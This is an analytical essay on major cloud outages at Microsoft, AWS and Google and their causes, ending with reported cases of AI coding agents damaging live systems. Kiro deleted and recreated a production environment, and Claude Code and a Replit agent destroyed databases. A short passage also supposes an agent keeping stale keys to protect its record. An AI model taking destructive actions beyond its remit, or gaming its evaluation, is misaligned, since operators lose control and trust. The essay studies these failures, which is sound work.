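Azure Active Directory publishes the details of its keys to a global location, according to a Microsoft analysis quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why Teams, Xbox Live, and Office 365 went down*. When a key went missing from this list, services that fetched the new version rejected tokens signed with that key because they could no longer verify them, even though the tokens and the users' passwords were valid. Services worldwide relied on the same list, so the mistake affected more than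 one region. The Stack (2021) reports that Office 365, Teams, Xbox Live and other services failed for millions of customers.

Microsoft was already adding protections to its process for releasing changes in stages, and it expected them to prevent this class of problem. The work was due to finish in mid-2021. The Stack quotes the company's admission that "it did not help in this case". A simpler precaution might have been enough. If the program had counted how many recent tokens each key had signed before removing it, it would probably have found that this key was still in use. Writing this check would not have required knowing about the bug or the migration.

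Microsoft restored the key's details after just over two hours, iTnews' *Wrongly removed key caused Azure Active Directory outage* reports, but some services took much longer to recover. HackersOnlineClub's *Azure AD Suffers Outage After Microsoft Mistakenly Removed Digital Keys* has a timeline apparently copied from Microsoft's analysis. It shows the Azure portal, where customers manage their cloud services, fully recovering at 01:50 UTC on 16 March, and Azure Storage recovering last, at 09:25, more than 14 hours after the outage began. Practical 365's *Failure to Authenticate Causes Users to Lose Access to Apps* reports that Microsoft warned the same day that some organisations might still see failures in Intune, its service for managing company devices.

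The delay probably arose because services keep their own copies of the key list and refresh them at different times. A service can use its copy to check tokens on its own, but it does not receive a correction to the central list until it next refreshes. Recovery therefore continued after the one entry was rolled back.

### A key from 2016

Microsoft had a separate identity system, with its own signing keys, for personal accounts such as Outlook.com accounts. The system was more than twenty years old, and staff replaced its keys infrequently and by hand. Microsoft had automated the task for business accounts and intended to do the same for personal ones, but had not by 2023. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft stopped replacing the personal-account keys entirely in 2021, after "a major cloud outage linked to the manual rotation process". It had no alert for keys that were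 too old. One key, created in 2016 and due for retirement in March 2021, remained valid.

The Board does not name or date the outage it means. It could be the outage of 15 March 2021, since the year fits and the old key was due to retire that month. But Microsoft attributed the March outage to an automatic program that managed keys for Azure Active Directory, while the Board describes a manual process for personal accounts. The Board may have meant a different outage, or it may have described the March one inaccurately.

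In May 2023 intruders used the 2016 key to forge tokens that let them read other people's e-mail. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Board reports that several sources believe it has ties to the Chinese government. The key was for personal accounts and should have given access only to personal mailboxes, but a second fault let it open the mailboxes of companies and government departments too.

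That fault began in 2018, when Microsoft, as a convenience for customers, started publishing the keys for personal and business accounts in a combined list so that one application could serve both. A service now had to check both that the signature was genuine and that the key was the right type for the account. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the documentation described the second check, but the software library that Microsoft supplied did not perform it. When the mail system's developers switched to the combined list in 2022, they assumed that the library performed both checks, although the people who maintained it presumably knew that it did not.

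Because of both faults, the key could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service for organisations. Storm-0558 used it selectively. According to the Board, the group entered accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

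Microsoft did not notice the intrusion, but the State Department detected it in mid-June through an alert its analysts had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. It had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated it.

Even then, Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or infected devices. It took ten days to discover that they were signing tokens with Microsoft's own key. British investigators spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices because Microsoft's early advice had led them to suspect that the intruders were stealing tokens from the devices. The forged tokens were hard to spot because they passed every test the mail system applied.

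Microsoft then withdrew the key, and its staff watched the intruders try and fail to create new tokens with it. No legitimate system still used the key, so every remaining use pointed to the intruders and helped Microsoft find the victims. By 3 July it had also replaced other signing keys for personal and business accounts. The Board mentions no resulting outage. This shows that Microsoft could replace the keys when it had to, but one replacement, made in an emergency with senior staff watching, doesn't prove that routine replacement would have been safe in 2021.

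### What remains unknown about the theft

Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 obtained the key, ranging from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it announced a probable answer. The signing system had crashed in April 2021, and the crash dump, an automatic record of its memory, had included the key by mistake. Staff had moved the crash dump to a less protected network to look for the cause of the crash, and Storm-0558 later broke into the account of an engineer who could read it.

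Microsoft has since withdrawn a central part of this explanation, because it never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. The Board objected that customers had meanwhile been judging their own risk in the belief that Microsoft knew the cause and had fixed it.

Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that the key left the protected system through an operational error and that the intruders reached it through an engineer's account. Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had recently bought, and it looked for documents about identity systems. But no direct evidence links that intrusion to the key, and Microsoft had not kept the logs that might have recorded the theft. Nobody has established when the intruders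 took the key or whether they took others, and Microsoft's post gives no later finding.

Much of the uncertainty about how the intruders got the key would not have mattered if Microsoft had retired it on time. The Board points out that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if the company had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating the task, or set up an alert that led someone to remove old keys.

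### Changing a system and leaving it alone

The Board called the decision to stop replacing keys "troubling", but suspending the manual procedure was a reasonable first step, because it had just contributed to a major outage. The mistake was to leave it suspended for two years with no replacement and no alert. An ageing key causes no symptoms, so nothing forced anyone to reconsider the decision, whereas an outage is obvious within minutes and customers demand an explanation.

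The Board recommends replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month. The Azure Active Directory outage is a fair objection, because there an automatic program removed the wrong key. Still, the damage was visible at once and Microsoft largely reversed it within a day, whereas nobody can take back the e-mails that Storm-0558 copied. Frequent replacement also gives a company regular practice. Few staff remember a procedure that they carry out by hand every few years, and the system around it may have changed completely since the last time.

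A company can also reduce how much depends on any one key. According to the Board, Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching entry. Amazon Web Services gives each customer separate keys for its users and roles, and derives narrower keys from them to sign individual requests. Either approach would have made the 2016 key much less useful. But a service that must check a database before admitting anyone will stop when that database stops, much as Google's services did in December 2020. Protecting against intruders can conflict with protecting against outages, and an operator has to decide how much of each protection to give up.

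A Google outage on 12 June 2025 exposed a gap in staged rollouts. The part that failed, Service Control, checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within its quota. It checks permissions rather than identity, but other services depend on it just as heavily. On 29 May, Google had released new quota checks region by region. According to a copy of Google's report published by Ventrata, an affected company, the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, so it never ran during the release.

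That policy change arrived two weeks later, with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region, according to Google's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Google (2025) listed Gmail, Calendar, Docs and Meet among the affected services and said the incident lasted about five hours.

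Google had released the code gradually but not the data it read. After the 2020 outage, IT World Canada reported that Google had set out to review its quota automation to keep global changes from taking effect so fast. The 2025 failure involved a different kind of quota, and Google had apparently not applied that lesson to the system that handled it.

An AI agent could plausibly have helped prevent Google's outage in December 2020. Comparing reported usage with actual traffic for thousands of services is tedious work for people, and the wrong figure could have been found before the grace period ended. Microsoft's old key is a harder case because people at the company already knew they had stopped replacing keys, so an agent that only reminded them might have changed nothing. One with the power to replace the keys could have ended the delay, but it could also have caused an outage. Since agents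 often act with their operator's permissions, an intruder who took control of it might have been able to forge tokens too.

The company would also have to decide how to judge such an agent. If it counted only the outages the agent caused, the agent could best protect its record by leaving every old key in place, a policy that would have looked successful between 2021 and the spring of 2023.

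## Automatic recovery that made failures worse: Amazon in 2025 and Microsoft in 2026

Cloud companies use programs to handle a broken machine without waiting for an engineer. The programs move traffic elsewhere, take the machine out of service, and restart or replace it, usually before customers notice. In outages at Amazon in October 2025 and Microsoft in November 2026, programs like these followed their rules and spread the failure. At Amazon, problems continued for nearly twelve hours after engineers repaired the original fault.

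### How Amazon updates a database's address

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing from groups of data centres called regions. The outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in its Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services use. The outage crippled the messaging app Signal for hours, and Amazon's Prime streaming and Amazon Music also failed, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the fullest account of the causes, with all times in US Pacific time.

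Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which directs them to load balancers, machines that spread requests over many servers. The database has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which need frequent changes as AWS adds capacity and hardware fails, so AWS uses two kinds of program to update them. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a new plan listing which ones should receive traffic for each address and what share each should get. The DNS Enactors carry out the plan by changing the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service.

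Three Enactors work independently in separate parts of the region, so updates can continue if one of them fails. AWS gave them as few dependencies as possible so that they would keep working in an emergency. Each Enactor picks up the latest plan, checks once that it is newer than the last plan applied, and then works through the list of addresses. If another Enactor is changing the same address, the Enactor retries until its own update succeeds.

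### An old plan over a new one

This design had a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which programs running at the same time finish their steps. The table shows how the fault emptied the record for DynamoDB's main address in the region. The plan numbers are invented, but the order of events follows AWS's account.

| Step | Event | Plan in force for the main address |
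| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 and starts applying it | 99 |
| 2 | A is held up at other addresses while the Planner writes plans 101 to 110 | 99 |
| 3 | Enactor B picks up plan 110 and quickly applies it to every address | 110 |
| 4 | B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 110 | 110 |
| 5 | A reaches the main address and writes plan 100 over plan 110 | 100 |
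| 6 | B's clean-up deletes plan 100 | none |

Enactor A's check was correct when A made it, but A did not repeat it before writing to the main address. Route 53 protected each change with a transaction, which prevents two Enactors from leaving a mixture of two plans in one record but evidently did not prevent a complete but outdated plan from replacing a newer one. The clean-up rule relied on very old plans no longer being in use, which was true as long as every Enactor worked at roughly normal speed. AWS did not explain why one Enactor had become so slow.

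At 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, the main address stopped pointing to any server. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three Enactors from applying a later plan, so engineers had to correct the record by hand.

Checking the plan's age again when writing it would have prevented this, if no other program could act between the check and the write. Amazon could also have designed the clean-up to skip any plan in use. DynamoDB would then have run on an outdated plan, which might have sent some traffic to the wrong load balancers, but programs would still have found the database.

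Ordinary tests can easily miss this kind of fault because it appears only with unusual timing, but a test that deliberately slowed down one Enactor might have exposed it. A person or an AI agent reading the code might also have noticed the gap between the check and the write, which is a common programming mistake. After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

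### The backlog after the repair

AWS's engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after it began. By 1:15 a.m. they had made temporary fixes that reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the work. They had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m., and customers could reach the database again within 15 minutes, as outdated copies of the DNS answers expired. But the wider outage lasted until 2:20 p.m., because other systems had broken while DynamoDB was unavailable and did not recover when it returned.

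The most important of these was EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical servers, which AWS calls droplets. It holds a lease on each one, a claim that expires unless the program checks on the server every few minutes. The checks need DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the two and a half hours the database was down. Virtual machines already running carried on normally, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

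When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that its attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The manager was working at full capacity without making progress, a condition that AWS calls "congestive collapse". The original fault was gone, but the backlog now sustained itself, so waiting would not have helped.

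AWS had no established recovery procedure for this situation, and its engineers tried several measures, taking care not to cause further damage. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, so new attempts could finish in time, and by 5:28 a.m. the manager had a lease on every server in the region.

An AI agent in the engineers' place would also have had no written procedure to follow. It could have proposed a restart, an obvious thing to try, but it would also have had to know that emptying these queues was safe. Here it was safe because the manager could request the leases again. In another system, the queue might contain customers' orders or messages, which a restart could destroy. The engineers also had to limit incoming work because the queues might otherwise have filled up again.

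AWS is adding tests of this recovery process to its existing tests of large-scale operation. The earlier tests presumably did not cover a case where the manager lost its leases across a whole region and had to renew them together.

### Health checks that removed working machines

The leases had also delayed Network Manager, the system that sends each new virtual machine the settings it needs to communicate with others, and it now had a large backlog of its own. From 6:21 a.m. the delays became serious. Customers could start new machines, but these had no working network connection until their settings arrived.

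This made the health checks in AWS's Network Load Balancer service unreliable. These checks regularly test machines so that the service can remove those that fail. The service began using new machines before their network settings had fully arrived, so checks alternated between failing and succeeding even when the machines were healthy. The service kept removing machines and putting them back, which overloaded the health-check system. The resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took even more capacity out of service.

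Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy machines back into service and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

A health check can fail because the machine is broken or because something is wrong with the check. The program treated every failure as a broken machine, much as Facebook's DNS servers had treated a lost connection as a local problem in 2021. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a failover. This limit doesn't require anyone to know why the checks are failing, because a sudden wave of failures is more likely to come from a shared cause than from many machines breaking independently.

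Automatic repair also prolonged the outage of Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data. When a Redshift machine's credentials expire without renewal, a program replaces the machine. During the outage, the program started replacements that it could not complete because EC2 could not supply new machines. This left the affected databases unable to answer queries. AWS's staff finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the official end of the outage.

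Customers could not get help from AWS for the first three hours either. Its support site had correctly failed over to another region, but a system that supplied account information was returning wrong data, so the site locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass this system if it failed to respond, but not if it returned wrong data.

### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

Microsoft's outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 until 16:10 the next day and ended less than five hours before the FAA's ground stop. Most affected users could not open their mailboxes in Exchange Online. Some British hospitals cancelled operations and went back to paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The same article cites the consultancy Anderson Economic Group's estimate of about $7 billion in losses but does not explain how the firm calculated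 it.

The failure began in a networking gateway, a large group of servers that receives users' connections and passes them to Exchange Online and other services. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot and AI agents, published a summary of the causes on 16 November, based on a preliminary report. Microsoft issued its final report on 20 November. The final report replaces the preliminary one, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

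The two accounts agree on the main sequence. In July, Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway servers. The fix contained a latent defect that could make a server stop responding under certain loads. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, an automatic system moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, from a separate gateway to the one that also served Exchange Online. About 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was out of service. Fifteen hours later, as demand in North America approached its daily peak, large numbers of servers began failing.

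Microsoft's traffic management then sent users from the failed servers to healthy ones. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that this happens often and is "critical to avoiding any interruption". This time, the rerouting raised the load on the remaining servers and triggered the same defect there. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive. This was tight coupling in Perrow's sense, because the failure spread before engineers understood it.

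Lamanna attributed the missing 14 per cent to an unrelated problem on the previous day. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which describes the final report, attributes it to maintenance. Both may be right, because Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft expected the affected servers to return through routine maintenance and automatic health processes. The servers may therefore have failed first and then waited for repair. The cause matters for prevention because a company can postpone planned maintenance, but not a fault, until a busy period has passed.

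It is also unclear which servers the 80 per cent covers. Lamanna's summary applies it to the gateway's servers in general, while El Cronista applies it to those in North America. A worldwide figure would mean that nearly the whole gateway had failed, but if it covers only North America, other regions may have kept much more of their capacity. The final report is the more authoritative document, but El Cronista's article is a short secondhand account of it and may have simplified the figure.

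Microsoft said soon after the outage began that it was "not related to cyber or AI", according to IBTimes Australia. Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365大規模障害、なぜ復旧に時間がかかった？* (2026) reports a similar denial in Microsoft's notices to customers, which specifically mention AI agents. Microsoft's final report also ruled out an attack and the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista. Microsoft had an interest in saying so, and no outside investigator appears to have checked. But ordinary automation could have caused the whole sequence Microsoft describes, without an attacker or an AI agent. It is unclear from the reports whether "AI tools" includes programs that help engineers write code, which would be relevant to the July fix.

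### A cascade in numbers

An example shows how three conditions, each tolerable alone, can together bring down a gateway. Its figures are invented, except for the 14 per cent of missing capacity. Suppose a gateway has 100 servers that share the load equally, and the defect makes a server fail when it receives more than 100 requests a second.

| Situation | Working servers | Total requests a second | Requests per server |
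| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal peak | 100 | 7,600 | 76 |
| 14 servers out of service | 86 | 7,600 | 88 |
| Teams traffic added, all servers working | 100 | 8,500 | 85 |
| Teams traffic added, 14 servers out | 86 | 8,500 | 99 |
| Two more servers fail | 84 | 8,500 | 101 |
| Another ten fail | 74 | 8,500 | 115 |
| Only 20 are left | 20 | 8,500 | 425 |

The gateway can handle either the missing servers or the Teams traffic alone. With both, each server is just below its limit, and if two more fail, all the others go over it. Real servers don't share the load equally, so they fail one after another, but each failure makes the next more likely.

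This result depends on the defect. If a server without it could handle 150 requests a second, the gateway would keep working as long as at least 57 servers were left. An engineer who checked the spare capacity that morning without knowing about the defect would have concluded that there was plenty.

The example also shows why rerouting was the wrong response. The 84 working servers can handle 8,400 requests a second, so the gateway could stop the cascade by refusing 100 of the 8,500, or slightly more than 1 per cent. Rerouting every request instead overloads the servers until almost no users are served. But refusing requests is harder to automate, because it means turning away some users to prevent a larger failure that may never come. If the program underestimates the limit, it causes a small outage for no reason.

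Diagnosis was difficult because an individual server receives far more requests than usual both when demand rises and when other servers disappear. Engineers received a high-priority alert at about 16:20 UTC. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, it took them until about 19:20 to establish that overall traffic had not increased and that the load came from missing servers. By then the cascade had passed its worst point, if Lamanna's figure of less than two hours is right. An AI agent with access to both the total traffic and the number of working servers could probably have worked out sooner that servers were missing, but it would still have had to find the defect.

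### What the tests and the rollout missed

The defect caused "lock contention". A lock lets only one task use a shared resource at a time, while others wait. Programmers often use locks to prevent race conditions such as the one at Amazon. But if too many tasks need the same lock, they queue up and the server can run out of processing power and memory.

Microsoft tested the gateway under load. ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the tests missed the defect "because of the traffic mix and SKUs (hardware models) used in our labs". The lab machines were mostly older and weaker than the newest ones in production, with fewer processor cores. A machine with more cores can run more tasks at once, so more tasks can compete for the same lock.

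Lock contention can be worse on newer, more powerful machines, so tests on older hardware can miss it. Testing on weaker hardware is normally a cautious choice, because software that copes with heavy traffic on an old machine should cope more easily on a new one. To notice this weakness in the tests, someone would have had to know that the test machines differed from production and that the July fix depended on a lock. The mix of traffic also mattered, so newer test hardware alone might not have exposed the defect.

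The staged rollout had a different weakness, because it could only show that the change was safe in the conditions that occurred while Microsoft was watching. Microsoft extended the rollout over several weeks and saw no problems, and the code then ran worldwide for more than three months. Google's faulty code in June 2025 had passed a staged rollout because it never ran during the release. Microsoft's code presumably ran all the time, but evidently not under a harmful combination of traffic, hardware and missing capacity. In November, Microsoft had no reason to keep watching it more closely than other code.

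Some warnings appeared in the last 15 hours. Information Age reports that isolated servers failed in some regions after the Teams traffic moved. Head Topics' *Microsoft November 12 Outage Caused by July Code Change and Failover Cascade*, an unsigned retelling of the preliminary report, adds that automatic repairs followed. If so, the repairs may have hidden the pattern by treating each failure as a separate event. Someone who connected the failures with the Teams move might have sent that traffic back to its former gateway before North America's working day began, if that gateway was working again.

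### Why the partitions did not contain it

Microsoft had divided the gateway so that a failure in one part would not reach the rest. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* describes thousands of capacity units, grouped into regions, with isolation between them. Lamanna said this isolation had failed because of "a separate issue", which he did not explain. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), written after the final report, also mentions a failed containment mechanism but does not say what was wrong with it.

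The planned repairs suggest that traffic from failed servers could move too freely between parts of the gateway. According to Windows Central, Microsoft intends to change how it distributes traffic and how Teams traffic responds to a failure, partition the gateway's capacity, and make its failure zones smaller. Partitions do little to contain a failure if the system responds by sending the failed partition's traffic to another one.

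Every part of the gateway also ran the same defective code, so the servers that received the diverted traffic had the same hidden weakness as those that had failed. The partitions might have limited the damage from a broken cable or a power failure, because neighbouring servers would still have worked.

Microsoft had a real alternative, a second gateway that it had built differently and kept independent. Lamanna said that Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps recovered earlier because they could move off the faulty gateway. Exchange Online could not. But a service that moves adds its load to the other gateway, as Teams did early on 12 November.

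### Why restarted servers failed again

Microsoft's engineers restarted servers to clear their stuck tasks, but as soon as they came back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers, which then stopped responding again. In the invented example, ten restarted servers receiving 8,500 requests a second would each get 850, more than eight times their limit. Avoiding this overload would require bringing back at least 85 servers together or limiting the gateway to 1,000 requests a second at first.

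Microsoft did some of both. Mynavi News reports that engineers restricted the amount and type of traffic, changed how the gateway distributed it, added virtual machines and rebuilt some servers with an earlier software configuration. They restored traffic in stages, checking at each stage that the servers remained stable. Microsoft's automatic recovery programs did not help, because the company had not designed them for a failure that affected so many servers at once.

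The permanent fix was to remove the July change, but the usual rollback tools could not quickly remove code that was several months old. Microsoft did not explain why in detail, but a likely reason is that it had made many other changes since July, and returning the servers to their July state would have undone those too. Engineers instead wrote a new update that restored the old behaviour of the affected code.

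Installing the update was slow. According to El Cronista, engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it from its failed state, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. iTnews reports that they worked on large groups of servers at once, in some cases more than half a region. The update began to take effect at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the first alert, and the main outage ended almost nine hours later.

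Exchange Online normally keeps trying to deliver a delayed message for 24 hours, but Microsoft extended this to 48. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and left a backlog, so some senders would probably have received failure notices without the extension. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

### When to stop the automation

Engineers at both companies had to restrain or work around programs that normally kept their services running. Amazon's engineers limited incoming requests and switched off automatic failover, and Microsoft's restricted traffic that the gateway would otherwise have accepted. In ordinary conditions, each of these actions would have made the service worse, so an operator that had learned only from ordinary incidents would have good reason to avoid them.

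The two failures looked similar from outside, with overloaded machines and growing queues. Restarting machines helped at Amazon because the management software was sound and only needed its backlog cleared. At Microsoft, the servers still contained the defect when they came back, so restarts didn't help until engineers controlled the traffic and removed the defect. An AI agent that chose a remedy by its past success rate could therefore choose badly in the most damaging failures, because large failures are rare and many have no precedent.

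An agent would also add another automatic system to those already running. If it restarted servers while the traffic manager was redirecting users and a health checker was removing machines, each could undo or amplify the others' changes. A company could reduce this danger by letting the agent pause the other programs, but a mistaken pause would leave the service without its normal protection. While Amazon kept automatic failover off for four and a half hours, people had to watch for the failures it usually handles.

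Limits on the speed and size of automatic actions are more dependable, because they work even when nobody has diagnosed the fault. Amazon plans to cap the removal of capacity and to slow incoming work to some of EC2's systems when their queues grow too long. The same limits could apply to an agent, which might be allowed to restart or remove only a few servers before a person reviews the result. Such limits would not have prevented the empty DNS record, which a single deletion caused, and they could slow a repair that requires restarting half a region.

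Windows Central says outages like Microsoft's should not recur if the company completes its planned changes. This is plausible for a cascade through the same gateway, but according to 365Fanatic, the work runs into 2027 and some of the steps have no date yet.

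## AI agents that damaged live systems

An AI agent works out its own steps, whereas the recovery programs at Amazon and Microsoft could take only the actions their designers had given them, such as moving traffic or removing a machine. In December 2025 an agent called Kiro reportedly chose to delete a live system at AWS, and in March 2026 bad advice from an AI tool contributed to an outage of Amazon's online shop. Amazon blames human error for both incidents.

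### Kiro, December 2025

Kiro, a programming tool that Amazon launched in July 2025, writes code and can act on its user's behalf. Amazon uses it internally and sells it to other companies. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the machines, settings and data on which a service runs. Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, was then interrupted for 13 hours in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. Four people gave this account to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's February 2026 report.

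Engineers often fix a broken test copy by deleting and rebuilding it, because this gives a clean start and no customer depends on the old copy. In production, doing the same cuts off users until the rebuild is finished. It isn't publicly known what problem the engineers had given Kiro, or whether Kiro had any information showing that customers were using this environment. Corey Quinn writes in a Last Week in AWS commentary, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, that Kiro used CloudFormation, an AWS tool that creates and removes whole groups of resources, but he gives no source.

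AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change. The newspaper's sources said that this requirement did not apply here, and that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon later acknowledged that the engineer's own permissions were also wider than they should have been.

It is less clear whether the engineer approved the deletion. Amazon says that Kiro by default asks its user before taking any action. If so, either the engineer accepted a bad plan or somebody had set Kiro to proceed without asking. In the latter case, Kiro was acting alone, the highest of the three degrees of freedom.

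### Amazon's reply and the second incident

In a public post on 20 February, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the cause was a misconfigured role, a set of permissions given to a user, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. Amazon also said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries.

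Amazon had already told the Financial Times that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". It called the engineer's excessive permissions "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. After the outage, it trained staff and made peer review mandatory for production access.

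TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The claim therefore depends on the accounts of anonymous employees. But Amazon wrote its post to correct the newspaper's errors, so it would have had good reason to deny the deletion if it had not happened.

Three of the employees also described an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

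Amazon first told the Financial Times that this second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. These statements are compatible, and Amazon has therefore conceded that a second event occurred. But neither side has described what Q did or what stopped working, so the incident adds little to the case against AI agents.

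### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shop had four severe incidents in one week in early March, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During the longest, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds that more than 22,000 people reported trouble to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, though complaints to one website are a poor measure of how many customers were affected. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

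Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of technology for Amazon's shop, used a weekly meeting to review the failures. A document prepared for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" going back to the third quarter of 2025, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. It also warned that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for new uses of generative AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, and CNBC also reported the deletion. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting a draft, and outsiders cannot tell which without the reports on the individual incidents.

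On 11 March, Amazon published a second rebuttal, saying that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the outage that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called the cause "unrelated to AI" in the same post, which is hard to reconcile with this description. Amazon seems to reason that its systems should have contained the engineer's mistake, wherever the advice came from.

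Part of the disagreement comes from wording. A change that a person writes on an assistant's advice is AI-assisted but not AI-written, so Amazon could deny that AI-written code was involved even though its own document mentioned AI-assisted changes. But the document described those changes as a factor in a trend lasting several months, and Amazon's rebuttal covers only one week's incidents.

The best figures come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarises:

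| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What customers saw | Wrong delivery times at checkout | No checkout, prices or account details |
| Reported cause | Amazon Q, in part | A production change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process |
| Lost orders | 120,000 | 6.3 million |

The documents also listed about 1.6 million errors for 2 March. Amazon did not dispute these figures in its rebuttal or in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, which includes a statement from the company. The lost-order figures are presumably estimates, since Amazon can't count orders that nobody placed, and some customers may have ordered later.

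The incident involving the wiki was presumably the one on 2 March, because Amazon acknowledges only one incident involving AI and the documents list Q as a trigger that day. If so, AI contributed to less than 2 per cent of the orders lost in the two outages. News stories that connected AI with the six-hour failure have little support.

Reports also differ on what Amazon changed. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denies. Business Insider described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the shop's most important systems, in which engineers would have to document each change and two people would review it. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". These requirements would apply whether or not an engineer used AI, so they are compatible with Amazon's denial. They would also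 address the skipped approval of 5 March.

Some developers had a different explanation, telling the Financial Times that critical incidents had increased after Amazon cut 16,000 jobs, according to Heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*. Amazon denies any connection. The company was increasing its use of AI while it cut staff, so the timing of any rise in incidents cannot show which was responsible.

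### A deleted course website

Engineer Alexey Grigorev has been more open about his mistake than Amazon has. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a new website. A small setup mistake on his new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish real resources from those it could safely delete. Instead of removing only duplicates, it started destroying the live site, including its network, services and a database with years of course data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from AWS support.

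Users of Claude Code can require it to ask before it takes certain actions. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish. In a similar case in July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which sells AI coding tools, deleted a company's database.

The circumstances of Grigorev's case differ from those of the two cases at Amazon:

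| | Kiro | Amazon's shop, 2 March | Grigorev's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Certain changes, not described publicly | Advising an engineer | Updating a new website |
| Information about the system | Unknown | An outdated wiki | A faulty setup that confused the live site with duplicates |
| Permissions | The engineer's own, wider than intended | None needed, since the engineer acted | Enough to delete the network, services and database |
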